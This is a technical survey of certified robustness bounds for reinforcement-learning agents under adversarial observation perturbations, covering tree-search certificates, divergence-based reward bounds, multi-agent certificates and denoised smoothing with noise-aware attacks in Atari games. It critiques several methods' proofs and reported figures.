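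### Which actions an attacker can cause

To follow the consequences of a perturbation larger than a state's certified radius, the search has to know which other actions become possible. Rank the actions by their smoothed values and write q1, q2, q3 and so on for the rescaled values. The top-k radius is

rₖ = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(q1) − Φ⁻¹(qₖ₊₁)).

If ε is below rₖ, the agent's action stays among the k best. For k = 1, rₖ is the ordinary certified radius. The proof for larger k is the same, except that the action ranked k + 1 replaces the runner-up.

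With rescaled values of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, the radii are r₁ = 0.199σ and r₂ = 0.389σ. An attacker with ε = 0.3σ therefore might cause the second-best action but cannot cause the third. The radii are pessimistic, so a perturbation that causes the second-best action may not exist. The tree can therefore contain paths that no attacker could cause, which may make the bound too low but never too high.

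### Growing the tree

1. Play the episode without an attack and compute the radii in every state. Put each alternative action into a priority queue, a list that always has the smallest radius at the front.
2. Take the first alternative from the queue and raise ε to its radius.
3. Go back to the state in question, take the alternative action and play on to the end. In each new state, follow every action that is possible at the current ε and put the others into the queue.
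4. Report the lowest return among all finished paths. This bound holds until ε reaches the next radius in the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty or ε reaches a limit chosen beforehand.

The set of possible actions changes only at certain radii, so the search can skip the radii in between. The defender needs a copy of the game that can return to earlier states, but doesn't need to know the game's rules.

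In an invented game with three steps and two actions, an agent that isn't attacked takes its preferred action each time and scores 10. The radii at its three steps are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.05. The other paths pass through four more states. If the attacker changes the first action, the radius at step 2 is 0.04. At step 3, the radius is 0.01 if the attacker changed only the first action, 0.02 if only the second, and 0.06 if both. A path becomes possible once ε reaches the largest radius among its changed steps.

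| Steps with a changed action | Possible from ε = | Return | Certified minimum from this ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.02 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.03 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.04 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Chaining would guarantee a return of 10 for ε below 0.01 and nothing beyond that. The tree still guarantees 8 for any ε below 0.03. At 0.03 the minimum drops to 4 rather than 6, because the changed first action leads to a state with a radius of only 0.01. The three original radii don't include this one because the agent never visits that state on the clean path.

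The same tree could also be used for an episode budget B, though Wu and colleagues use it only for per-step budgets. To change the action at any step, the attacker needs a perturbation at least as large as that step's radius. Changing the actions at steps 1 and 2 therefore requires B to be at least √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, while a per-step budget of ε = 0.04 is enough.

Pruning keeps the tree smaller. If no reward is negative, the total on a path never falls, so the search can abandon a path as soon as its total reaches the lowest return found so far. In the example, if the agent already has 8 points after a changed second action, the search can skip the changed third action because it cannot bring the minimum below 8. Wu and colleagues also suggest running a simulated attack first. Any return obtained under the attack is an upper limit on the minimum at that ε, so pruning can start earlier.

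The second shortcut, memoisation, stores the search's results for a state and reuses them when another path reaches that state. In Pong, moving the paddle up and then down may lead to the same state as moving it down and then up.

Pruning is unsafe in ordinary Pong, where conceding a goal subtracts a point. Wu and colleagues changed the scoring of one game so that losing a ball scores zero points (they name Freeway, but the description fits Pong). With this scoring, the bound gives a minimum for the goals the agent scores but doesn't limit how many it concedes.

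### Why an adaptive attacker gains nothing

As with chained certificates, the radii hold however the attacker picks the perturbation, so an adaptive attacker always follows some path in the tree. The search takes the minimum over all paths, so it does not matter when the attacker made its choices. Wu and colleagues therefore exempt CROP-LoRE from the limitation they acknowledge for their bounds on the mean and percentiles.

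The argument requires that a perturbation affect later steps only through the action it causes. This is true in the paper's setting, but not if perturbed frames stay in the agent's memory. If the agent stacks four frames and the attacker can change each new one by up to b, the defender should use the bound for ε = 2b.

### How large the tree gets

Wu and colleagues put the running time at the order of

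H · |S| · (log |S| + |A| · T),

where |S| is the number of states the search explores, |A| the number of actions and T the time to smooth the Q-function in one state. The logarithm is the cost of keeping the queue in order. The problem is |S|, which in the worst case grows exponentially. Wu and colleagues suspect that a sound worst-case certificate may have to explore all possible states unless it uses specific knowledge of the game.

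Their searches took from a few hours to four or five days. At 2 seconds per state, the fastest speed they report, five days is enough for 216,000 states, which would cover a full tree with two possible actions per step for only 17 steps. They still searched Atari episodes of 200 steps, which is feasible only if the attacker can change few actions or if the shortcuts remove most of the tree. For CartPole and a simulated motorway, they cut the horizon to 10 steps because these tasks give rewards so often. Pruning presumably helps little there, since all paths collect reward at a similar rate and none reaches the current minimum until near the end. A guarantee for 10 steps of CartPole has little bearing on whether the agent can balance the pole for 200.

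Using fewer noisy copies per state reduces the computation for each state but can make the tree larger. When the sampled averages of two actions are too close to separate, CROP-LoRE sets the radius to zero and treats both actions as possible from the start. With 10,000 copies, this happens whenever the averages differ by less than about 2.4% of the range of values. Sun and colleagues, who consider 10,000 copies impractical, computed radii for averaged Q-values with 100 copies and got zero for seven of nine combinations of agent and game, which would make a search branch at almost every state.

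Counting votes often gives larger radii from the same number of copies, which makes the tree smaller. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) combines voting with a tree search for teams of agents.

### Thousands of estimates that must all be right

The certificate depends on every radius being correct, because one false radius can hide the branch with the lowest return. With a 5% chance of error at each state, a search through thousands of states has practically no guaranteed confidence. Wu and colleagues assume that few steps are attacked, but their own threat model allows a perturbation at every step.

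The defender can again repair this by setting a maximum number of states for the search and then dividing α. For 216,000 states with two actions each, the search needs 432,000 correct confidence limits. Dividing 0.05 by that number widens the sampling margin from 0.0122 to 0.0283. In the earlier example with rescaled values of 0.70 and 0.55, the radius falls from 0.166σ to 0.124σ. Losing a quarter of the radius seems worthwhile to make the confidence level valid for the whole search, though smaller radii also make the tree larger.

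Sampling error in the deployed agent matters more here than for a single action, because one error near the edge of a radius can lead the agent to states that the search never explored. A defender could reduce this risk by having the search treat each action as possible at perturbation sizes slightly below its radius.

### The memorised winning sequence

In a fully deterministic Atari game, an agent can win by replaying a memorised sequence of actions and ignoring the screen, which is why Kumar and colleagues made their games repeat some actions at random. CROP-LoRE could certify a perfect score for such an agent against perturbations of any size. Suppose the agent has a step counter and always assigns the highest possible value to the memorised action and the lowest to the others. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.05, every radius is then about 2.25σ, and the tree has a single path for any smaller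 ε. Because noise doesn't change the agent's actions, the defender can keep raising σ, and with it the radius, without lowering the score.

When the game randomly repeats the agent's actions, a memorised sequence soon stops matching the state of the game, and the agent needs its observations to recover. Wu and colleagues could not use this remedy for memorisation because their search requires a fixed seed.

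The memorising agent's certificate is correct, but a high bound in a game with a fixed seed does not by itself show that an agent can cope with perturbed pictures. The bound may not hold for another seed or starting position, where the memorised sequence could fail even without an attack.

The agents that Wu and colleagues tested were ordinary networks that received frames and had no step counter. In Freeway, three of the six agents lost much of their score as the noise increased, so they clearly relied on the picture. The other three kept their score at σ = 4.0, which is four times the full brightness range of a pixel. Perhaps averaging over 10,000 noisy copies preserved enough of the picture for them, or perhaps they hardly needed it, because a chicken that keeps walking forward also gets across the road quite often. The certificate is equally valid in both cases, so it does not help to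 tell them apart.

The objection is much weaker for a task that really is deterministic and always starts in the same state, because a user who only wants that task done has no reason to mind if the agent has memorised it.

### Random environments

A simple way to handle randomness would be to add a branch for every random event. The resulting bound would be valid, but it would assume that the attacker chooses the random events as well as the observations. For example, if a game can repeat the previous action at any step, one path in the tree has the paddle stuck in a corner for the whole episode. That path is extremely unlikely, but the bound is the minimum over all paths regardless of their probability, so it would probably be vacuous.

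A more promising approach is to fix the random outcomes in advance. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application* (2025) describes trajectory trees, a technique from 1999 for estimating how well policies perform. For each action in each state of the tree, the technique samples one next state and keeps it. Each tree is then a deterministic game, and the random environment is equivalent to a probability distribution over such games.

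A defender could sample many trees, run the search on each, and average the minimum returns. This average, minus a margin for sampling error, would be a valid lower bound on the mean return under any adaptive attack. The bound would be pessimistic because each minimum is computed as if the attacker knew all future random events in the tree. It would also be slow to compute, since each tree may take hours or days to search and the Hoeffding margin with 100 trees is still 12% of the range of possible returns.

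No published certificate appears to have extended CROP-LoRE's search in this way. Later work on random environments has mostly gone back to bounding averages. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the mean return using sampled episodes. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) builds on that method and allows random transitions. It replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to optimise over, so it does not need a search tree.

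## Bounds for other norms, for risk and for teams of agents

The reward bounds so far assume an attacker limited in l2 norm and apply to the mean, a percentile or the minimum of one agent's return. In *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (*ReCePS*), Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) propose a single method for several norms. Li, Panda and Xiang later extended the method to a score that penalises risk.

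### Searching a larger set of attacks

An attack on the σ-randomized policy changes how likely each possible episode is. The defender wants to know the lowest mean return over all the distributions of episodes that an attacker within budget could produce, but this set is hard to minimize over directly. ReCePS replaces it with a larger set that contains all distributions within a certain divergence of the unattacked one. The minimum over the larger set cannot be higher than the minimum over the original, so it is a valid lower bound.

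For any episode, let L be its likelihood under attack divided by its likelihood without one. An f-divergence is the average E[f(L)] over unattacked noisy episodes, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. It is zero if the attack changes nothing. Suppose that no attack within the budget can push the divergence above d. Then the mean of the return J under attack is at least

max over ν > 0 and η of ν(η − E[f\*(η + d − J/ν)]),

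where f\*(x) is the largest value of xy − f(y) over y ≥ 0.

This formula is the convex dual of the original problem, so the defender searches over two numbers instead of all distributions. The first, ν, penalizes divergence, and the second, η, makes the attacked probabilities add up to 1. Any choice of the two gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes it looser. ReCePS chooses them using 1,000 episodes, then runs 10,000 more to estimate the average, with a Hoeffding margin.

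For an l2 budget, ReCePS uses the hockey-stick divergence, f(x) = max(x − λ, 0) − max(1 − λ, 0), where the defender picks λ. With Gaussian noise and λ ≥ 1, its limit is

δ(λ) = Φ(B/2σ − (σ/B) ln λ) − λΦ(−B/2σ − (σ/B) ln λ).

In plain terms, the attacker can raise the probability of any event from p to at most λp + δ(λ). If the lowest possible return is 0, the dual simplifies to

max over t of t(1 − δ(λ)) − λE[max(t − J, 0)].

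### Comparison with the earlier bounds

Mu and colleagues argue that ReCePS is always at least as tight as the bound of Kumar and colleagues, which applies the theorem at every return threshold. This cannot be right if both methods use the exact distribution of the clean return. Take a one-step game in which the return falls as the first noise coordinate rises. An attacker who adds B to that coordinate lowers the probability of reaching each threshold to exactly the value in the theorem, for all thresholds at once. Therefore, no tighter bound than the threshold bound can be proved from the return distribution, B and σ.

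ReCePS with a single λ usually gives a weaker bound. The table again uses the invented game with scores from 0 to 3 and ignores sampling error.

| Bound on the mean | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem at every threshold | 1.97 | 1.06 |
| ReCePS, hockey-stick divergence with the best λ | 1.71 | 0.91 |
| ReCePS, total variation | 1.49 | 0.59 |

In a win-or-lose game there is only one threshold, and ReCePS with the best λ gives exactly the bound of Kumar and colleagues.

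The published experiments nevertheless show higher bounds for ReCePS. Mu and colleagues tested CartPole, Freeway and Mountain Car, which has continuous actions, at 99% confidence. Their curves show an advantage that grows with the budget and is largest in Freeway. The advantage shrinks as σ rises, which they attribute to the returns varying more and their average being harder to estimate.

Differences in sampling margins or in the number of thresholds could account for some of the advantage. A more worrying possibility is that the computation treats the lowest sampled return as the lowest possible one. For the hockey-stick divergence, the dual is valid only if η ≤ ν(1 − d) + J for every return J that could occur. If a program checks this condition only for the sampled returns, the computed bound can hardly fall below the lowest of them. The threshold method allows for unseen episodes that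 are worse than any in the sample, and at large budgets this lowers its bound sharply. Anyone reusing ReCePS should use the minimum return the game's rules allow. They should also fix λ before playing the final 10,000 episodes, since Mu and colleagues tune it for the best certificate.

Mu and colleagues found that the mean bound of Wu and colleagues was much weaker than the other two, as one would expect from its loose constant and per-step budget.

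ReCePS took 0.016 seconds per budget in CartPole, compared with 0.039 seconds for the threshold method, and both took about 0.03 seconds in Freeway. These times hardly matter because playing the sampled episodes takes far longer.

### Whether the argument covers adaptive attackers

Mu and colleagues claim that ReCePS covers adaptive adversaries. To get the limit d, they place the whole budget in the first coordinate of the first perturbation, following Kumar and colleagues. Li and colleagues describe this step as an assumption that the attacker perturbs only the initial state, and defend it by arguing that an early perturbation affects everything afterwards.

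Taken literally, that assumption would exclude nearly every attacker of interest, including one who waits until the ball reaches the paddle. The proof by Kumar and colleagues doesn't justify the assumption, because it doesn't show that an attacker in the original game can do just as well by acting only at the start.

The shorter proof by Khilji and colleagues fills this gap by showing that, for any attacker who uses the whole budget, L has the same distribution as for a single perturbation of length B. An f-divergence depends only on the distribution of L, so it is the same in both cases. The argument with the imaginary extra step shows that an attacker who leaves some of the budget unused cannot exceed this value. So the limit d that ReCePS computes from one perturbation holds against every adaptive adversary with an l2 budget, though the paper's own argument is not enough to prove it.

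### Other norms and changed actions

An l1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels in all frames. ReCePS handles it with the total variation divergence, f(x) = ½|x − 1|. Li and colleagues prove that this divergence is at most 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1 for an l1 budget of B. The formula printed in ReCePS is different and must be a mistake, because it gives 0.32 instead of 0 for a budget of zero.

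The proof by Li and colleagues relies on the fact that the l2 size of a perturbation never exceeds its l1 size. The ordinary l2 theorem therefore already covers an l1 budget of B, and as the table shows, it gives a better bound than total variation. This bound can't be improved for Gaussian noise, since an l1 attacker may put the whole budget into one pixel, where the l1 and l2 sizes are equal. Li and colleagues state their framework for every lp norm with finite p ≥ 1 but work out limits only for l1 and l2.

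The l0 certificate in ReCePS covers an attacker who changes the agent's actions, rather than its observations, at a limited number of steps. As a defence, the agent takes another action with a fixed probability e at each step. ReCePS measures the effect of the attack with a Rényi divergence, another way of comparing distributions. This divergence adds up over the changed steps.

In a simpler calculation with two actions and e = 0.1, changing one action makes any outcome at most 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely. If the agent fails in 0.1% of unattacked episodes, it fails in at most 0.9% after one change and 8.1% after two. After three the limit is 73%, so the guarantee weakens quickly. It also requires the agent to take a tenth of its actions at random. Mu and colleagues report that a higher e makes the agent more robust in CartPole.

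### A bound on a score that penalises variance

Two agents can have the same mean return and very different risks. Li and colleagues certify the exponential utility of the return,

U = (1/β) ln E[exp(βJ)], with β < 0.

For β close to zero, U is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalises variance more. An agent that always scores 2 has a utility of 2. At β = −1, an agent that scores 1 or 3 with equal probability has the same mean but a utility of 1.57.

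Li and colleagues use the same relaxation as ReCePS, with exp(βJ) in place of the return. The attacker now wants to make E[exp(βJ)] as large as possible, and the dual becomes

v = max over ξ > 0 and η of ξ(η − E[f\*(η + d + exp(βJ)/ξ)]).

The certified utility is (1/β) ln(−v).

A defender who has already computed the pessimistic distribution from the DKW limits does not need this optimisation. Under any attack within the budget, the return is at least as likely to reach each threshold as under that distribution, so its utility is at least as high. In the invented game at B = σ, where the certified mean was 1.84, the certified utility at β = −1 is 1.27, compared with a utility of 2.37 without an attack.

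The more original part of the paper concerns training. Li and colleagues trained agents with different values of β and compared their certified bounds, both for the ordinary mean and for several levels of risk aversion. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, the certified mean improved as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then dropped at −0.8. They report similar patterns for the risk-averse scores, and in CartPole and a machine replacement problem.

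The machine replacement problem suggests why. A machine's wear increases at random through ten levels, and at each step the agent either repairs it at a cost of 2 or waits. At the last level it must repair, at a cost of 5. The best policy repairs once the wear passes some threshold, and risk-averse training lowers this threshold. To prevent a repair, an attacker must then make a badly worn machine look much less worn than it is, which takes a larger perturbation. If the threshold is too low, the agent wastes money on repairs even when nobody attacks, and the certified bound falls.

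This explanation is plausible, but the Lunar Lander curves are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The smoothing noise is σ = 0.05, and the budgets go up to 1, or 20σ. Even an agent that failed in one of a billion unattacked episodes would have a guaranteed success rate of about 0.003% at 10σ. At such budgets, a correct bound is practically the lowest possible return, whichever policy the defender trained. Li and colleagues report that risk-averse training helps most when budgets are large, but differences between the curves at the largest budgets cannot reflect real guarantees.

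The paper's printed limit for the hockey-stick divergence also contains ln λ/(2B) instead of (σ/B) ln λ. The two terms are equal only when σ = 0.5, the value used in the machine replacement experiment. With σ = 0.05, B = 0.1 and λ = 2, the correct limit is 0.57 and the printed one is 0.007. This may be only a misprint, but if the code contains the same error, many of the Lunar Lander and CartPole bounds are too high.

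*CAMP in the Odyssey* reported training agents for larger certificates in 2025, before the work of Li and colleagues, who believe they are the first to try to raise such certificates and not just compute them.

### Teams of agents

Before ReCePS, Mu and colleagues published a method for cooperating agents that share one reward. Each agent has its own observation and policy. The defender adds noise to all observations, counts votes for each agent's action separately, and computes a certified radius for each agent. The team's joint action is safe up to the smallest of these radii if all of them are correct.

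If each of N agents has probability α of getting a false radius, the chance of at least one false radius can reach Nα. With four agents and α = 0.01, that chance is up to 4% per step, and over 200 steps all 800 radii must be correct.

Dividing α by the number of tests would solve this, but Mu and colleagues consider it too conservative and use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead. For each agent, they calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that its leading action has less than half of the votes under noise. They multiply this p-value by an importance factor, which measures how much the team's estimated value depends on that agent's action. The procedure then sorts the N adjusted p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/N, and accepts the k agents with the smallest adjusted p-values.

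This correction is too weak for a team, because Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false certificates among those issued, while the team's joint action is safe only if none is false. Multiplying the p-values by importance weakens the guarantee further. A p-value of 0.3 is no evidence that an agent's action is stable, but an importance factor of 0.02 turns it into 0.006, which passes at α = 0.01. The result also depends on the units of reward, since doubling all rewards doubles the importance factors. Agents that fail the test drop out of the calculation, so the reported radius doesn't cover their actions.

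When all 10,000 noisy copies yield the same action, the conservative correction lowers α from 0.01 to 0.01/800 and the certified radius from 3.31σ to 3.05σ. This 8% reduction in radius seems acceptable in exchange for a valid joint statement.

The method bounds the team's reward by searching a tree of joint actions. It follows an agent's two leading actions when the weighted p-value is too high, and only the leading one otherwise. The table shows the results at σ = 0.1 for two small games. VDN adds up the agents' values during training, while QMIX combines them with a neural network.

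| Training method | Game | Agents | Perturbation covered | Reported lower bound on team reward | Reward under a simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | Checkers | 2 | 0.0309 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| QMIX | Checkers | 2 | 0.0384 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| VDN | Switch | 4 | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| QMIX | Switch | 4 | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

Mu and colleagues suggest that VDN gets higher rewards but smaller radii because it lets some agents rely on others that have already learned a good strategy.

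The problems with the p-values also affect the bounds in the table. With three or more actions, the search also uses too large a radius when it follows two of them. Within that radius, the two together keep more than half of the votes, but a third action could still win with 48% if they had 26% each. To guarantee that one of the two wins, they would need more than two thirds of the votes together, which reduces the radius by 0.43σ.

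Mu and colleagues also ran their search on a single agent in Freeway and got higher bounds than Wu and colleagues' search did. However, one method counts votes and the other averages Q-values, so the bounds apply to different policies.

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives a simpler way to bound the team's return. The defender treats all the agents as one system that receives one long observation with independent noise in every coordinate, and estimates the distribution of the team's return from sampled episodes. This requires no certificates for individual agents, but the attacker's total budget grows with the size of the team. If an attacker can perturb each of N agents by ε at each of H steps, the budget is B = ε√(NH), so the defender has to cover twice as large a budget for four agents as for one.

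### Observations limited to valid pixel values

In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji and colleagues study what happens when a system discards some of its noisy samples. They show that clipping noisy values to a permitted range, such as 0 to 1 for brightness in a camera image, leaves the ordinary certificate valid because the clipping rule is the same with and without an attack. Redrawing noise until every value is in range also preserves the single-step certificate, since the set of valid images is convex. Neither result gives a larger radius from the ordinary formula, and the paper does not tighten the bounds by excluding images with values outside the range.

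Restricting the attacker to valid images would not help much by itself. Every pixel can move by at least 0.5 in one direction, so in a frame of 7,056 pixels the attacker always has a valid perturbation of any length up to 42. The worst-case policy could be sensitive to that direction. Clipping the noisy frames removes information that an attack could exploit, so a sharper bound may exist for clipped frames. Khilji and colleagues do not derive one, but they refer to methods that use a known input range for classifiers.

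### Choosing a bound

The choice depends mainly on the claim the defender wants to make and on whether the environment is random.

| Claim | Suitable bound | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps its action in a given state | Certified radius from averaged values or votes | The deployed agent smooths in the same way |
| The agent wins at least a given share of games | Clopper-Pearson limit, then the theorem | Independent episodes and an l2 budget B |
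| The mean return stays above a value | DKW limits, then the theorem at each threshold | A known minimum return |
| The median or another percentile stays above a value | Percentile bound with B = ε√H or an episode budget | Enough episodes for the chosen budget |
| The exponential utility stays above a value | Utility of the pessimistic distribution | A known minimum return and β fixed in advance |
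| No attacked episode scores below a value | Tree search | A deterministic game and one starting state |
| The return survives a few changed actions | ReCePS for l0 budgets | An agent that sometimes takes other actions at random |
| A team keeps its joint action | Smallest radius, with α divided by the number of tests | Valid radii for all agents |

For an l1 budget, the defender can use the l2 bounds for a budget of the same size. A defender who is unsure whether users will care about the mean, the median or the risk can compute bounds on all three from the pessimistic distribution. These bounds hold simultaneously at the stated confidence because they all depend on the same DKW limits.

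## Obtaining an agent that plays well under noise

All the reward bounds depend on how well the smoothed agent plays when nobody attacks. More noise extends the bounds to larger attack budgets but makes the agent play worse, and beyond some noise level the lost reward outweighs the added robustness.

That point depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that one Pong agent wins 99% of rounds at σ = 0.1 and another, trained for more noise, wins 90% at σ = 0.2. For an episode budget of 0.1, the first agent has the higher guaranteed win rate, 91% compared with 78%. For a budget of 0.3, the second does, 41% compared with 25%. The guaranteed rates are equal at B ≈ 0.21, and above that budget more noise gives the better guarantee.

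Sun and colleagues measured how play declines in three Atari games, using a separately trained agent for each noise level. The table gives the scores without an attack. The best possible score in Pong is 21.

| σ | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 45,180 |
| 0.05 | 21.0 | 33.6 | 47,480 |
| 0.10 | 20.4 | 34.0 | 39,200 |
| 0.15 | 18.8 | 26.4 | 16,860 |

As the smoothing noise σ increases, the agent's performance hardly changes at first and then drops quickly. Before the drop, the perturbation budget that a given guarantee covers grows in proportion to σ, so for larger budgets the best σ is probably close to where the drop begins.

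### Training on noisy observations

The simplest way to get an agent that tolerates noise is to train it on noisy observations from the start. Kumar and colleagues did this with an otherwise standard DQN. For one-round Pong, they trained for 10 million time steps, paused every 100,000 steps to play 100 validation episodes, and kept the network with the best score, choosing the earlier one in a tie. Training was unstable in Freeway, so they repeated it five times at each noise level.

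The rule for choosing the network also has a weakness in games that an agent nearly always wins. A network that wins 97% of Pong rounds has about a 5% chance of winning all 100 validation rounds. If that happens early in training, no later network can beat its score, even if it wins 99.5% of rounds. At B = 2σ, the first network has a guaranteed win rate of 45% and the second 72%. In Cartpole, training stopped at the first perfect average over ten episodes. An agent that drops the pole in one episode out of ten would achieve this 35% of the time. The certificates remain valid because they come from 10,000 episodes played with the final agent, but they may be lower than the training run could have produced. A defender can avoid this with little extra computation by playing a few thousand validation episodes with the most promising networks.

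### Robustly trained networks as a starting point

A defender can also start from a network that somebody has trained to resist attacks. Three kinds of training are common.

- Adversarial training replaces some of the training observations with attacked ones, so that the agent learns to act well on both.
- The SA-MDP penalty of Zhang and colleagues also has a version for policies that output action probabilities. It is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between the probabilities for the clean observation and those for any perturbed observation within the budget.
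- RADIAL also adds a penalty, but computes it from verification bounds, which limit what the network could output for any observation within the budget.

None of these methods prepares an agent for Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues perturbed each pixel by at most one brightness level, whereas noise with σ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 25 levels.

Sun and colleagues showed how badly such agents can play under noise. They added noise, only at test time, to four trained DQN agents, one ordinary and three robust. With σ = 0.1, all four lost Pong 21–0 or nearly so, although they won by about the same margin without noise. Across the three games, smoothing cut the agents' scores to between 0.25 and 0.42, on a scale where the ordinary agent without noise scores 1.

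In Freeway, the four smoothed agents all scored 22.2, with the same standard deviation. Perhaps the noise made them all ignore the picture and walk straight ahead. The RADIAL agent and one other robust agent still scored 22.2 under simulated attacks of every strength, as expected if they ignored the picture. The ordinary agent's score fell to 0 under attack, so it must still have reacted to the picture.

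These results show that adding noise only at test time is not enough, but they are weak evidence about smoothed agents in general. Kumar and colleagues also used noise in training, and used DQN for three of their four tasks, although Sun and colleagues write that earlier work smoothed agents only at test time and list policy smoothing as having no DQN version. The Pong comparison also uses several times more noise than the 0.01 to 0.03 that Wu and colleagues found best for most of their agents.

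### S-DQN: removing the noise before choosing an action

Sun and colleagues propose S-DQN for games with discrete actions. It places a denoising network in front of a trained Q-network. The denoiser cleans up the noisy image, and the Q-network computes its values from the result. Training changes only the denoiser.

1. Add noise to the current observation, pass it through the denoiser, and take the action with the highest Q-value, or occasionally a random action.
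2. Store the clean observation, the action, the reward and the next clean observation.
3. Draw stored examples, add fresh noise, and pass them through the denoiser again.
4. Adjust the denoiser to reduce λ₁L_R + λ₂L_TD, where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights.

The reconstruction loss L_R is the mean squared difference between the denoised image and the clean one. The temporal-difference loss L_TD measures the difference between the Q-value computed from the denoised image and the usual DQN target. The target uses the clean next observation, so noise does not affect it.

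Combining the two losses makes sense because L_R alone would barely penalise a denoiser for erasing the ball in Pong, which covers only a few of the 7,056 pixels. Erasing the ball would change the Q-values, though, and L_TD would penalise that.

The certificates remain valid with the denoiser because it and the Q-network together form the base policy, and the theorems hold for any base policy. Training S-DQN took about 12 hours for 300,000 frames, compared with 17 hours for RADIAL and 40 for the SA-MDP method, but it also needs a trained Q-network to start from.

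Without the denoiser, the same training failed completely, with scores of −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway. Sun and colleagues conclude that S-DQN agents are hard to train without a denoiser. But Kumar and colleagues trained DQN agents on noisy frames without one and got useful certificates for one-round Pong, though they used over 30 times as many training steps. The denoiser may therefore mainly save training time.

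### A stronger attack on smoothed agents

A common way to attack a network is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the observation in many small steps, each in the direction that most lowers the chosen action's score relative to the others. Ordinary PGD computes these directions on an observation without noise, but the base policy of a smoothed agent only receives noisy observations. Sun and colleagues' version, S-PGD, adds fresh noise to the observation before each step so that the perturbation works for typical noise.

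With a maximum change of 0.05 per pixel, ordinary PGD cut the score of an S-DQN agent in Freeway from 34 to 32, while S-PGD cut it to 6.6. In RoadRunner, the score fell from 47,480 to 17,740 with PGD and to 0 with S-PGD. On average over the three games, PGD removed 24% of the reward and S-PGD removed 62%. Tests with ordinary PGD can therefore make a smoothed agent look much more robust than it is.

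However, an attack that accounts for the noise can still be weak. Kumar and colleagues had already attacked their smoothed agents by averaging over 128 noise vectors, with little success. They point out that an agent that draws one noise vector per step acts on that vector, not the average, so a perturbation that works on average can fail at the step that matters.

The next table shows scores without an attack and under attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.05. Sun and colleagues used S-PGD against all smoothed agents and PGD against the others, and averaged the attacked scores over only five episodes.

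| Agent | Pong: clean / attacked | Freeway: clean / attacked | RoadRunner: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0 | 48,320 / 0 |
| DQN, noise only at test time | −20.8 / −21.0 | 22.2 / 0 | 29,640 / 0 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 / −21.0 | 32.6 / 21.0 | 39,620 / 620 |
| RADIAL, noise only at test time | −21.0 / −21.0 | 22.2 / 22.2 | 13,420 / 3,180 |
| S-DQN on a DQN | 20.4 / 18.4 | 34.0 / 6.6 | 47,480 / 0 |
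| S-DQN on RADIAL | 21.0 / 20.8 | 33.0 / 32.0 | 39,380 / 13,020 |

S-DQN restores almost all of the clean performance, and combining it with RADIAL gives by far the best results under attack. Another attack, which learns to pick the direction of the perturbation, did more damage to the combined agent in Pong, cutting its score to 14.0. Training S-DQN against S-PGD helped in Freeway but not in Pong, where the agent scored only 1.6 at the largest budget.

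### What the S-DQN certificates cover

Sun and colleagues certify both single actions and whole episodes. The average certified radius of S-DQN on RADIAL was 0.104 in Pong, 0.113 in Freeway and 0.058 in RoadRunner. These radii are close to the largest possible with the 100 noisy copies they used, which is 1.16σ even when the vote is unanimous, or 0.116 in Pong and Freeway (σ = 0.1) and 0.058 in RoadRunner (σ = 0.05). The same agents could probably get much larger radii from more copies.

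The whole-episode certificates use the percentile bound with a per-step budget ε and H = 2,500. At ε = 0.005, S-DQN with a RADIAL base agent had a certified median score of 18 in Pong and 28 in Freeway. Adding noise only at test time gave −21 in Pong for every base agent. The improvement is large, but the budget is small. Spread evenly over one frame, it changes each pixel by 0.00006, while the simulated attacks changed pixels by up to 0.05. The high scores under those attacks are therefore experimental results that the certificates do not cover.

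Some of the reward bounds are also too high for the number of episodes played. In RoadRunner, the three largest budgets are 3σ, 4σ and 5σ, but 1,000 episodes can support a bound on the median only up to 2.75σ. The published figures for S-DQN on RADIAL at these budgets are 21,612, 14,163 and 14,001. These match the formula's output if a program interpolates between a lowest sampled return of 14,000 and a second-lowest of 21,800. Beyond 2.75σ, a sound procedure would report only the lowest score the game allows.

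The cause is that Sun and colleagues subtract the sampling margin from 50%, before shifting the percentile, although the relevant uncertainty is in the tail. At 2.5σ, the largest budget in Pong and Freeway, their procedure picks roughly the fifth-lowest of 1,000 returns, which gives about 74% confidence instead of 95%. The binomial sum of Wu and colleagues would allow only the second-lowest. In these two games the correction would probably lower the result by only a few points, because the agents' scores vary little.

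The scores and the certificates are also for slightly different policies. The reward bounds are for an agent that draws one noise vector per step, which scored 18.2 in Pong. The score of 20.4 apparently comes from a vote over five noisy copies of each observation. That vote could be bounded too, but the bound would have to count a perturbation as √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large, because it appears in all five copies. The action certificates use 100 copies, which took 0.115 seconds per step, more than the 0.07 seconds available at normal game speed, while ten copies took 0.011 seconds.

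### S-PPO: smoothing continuous actions

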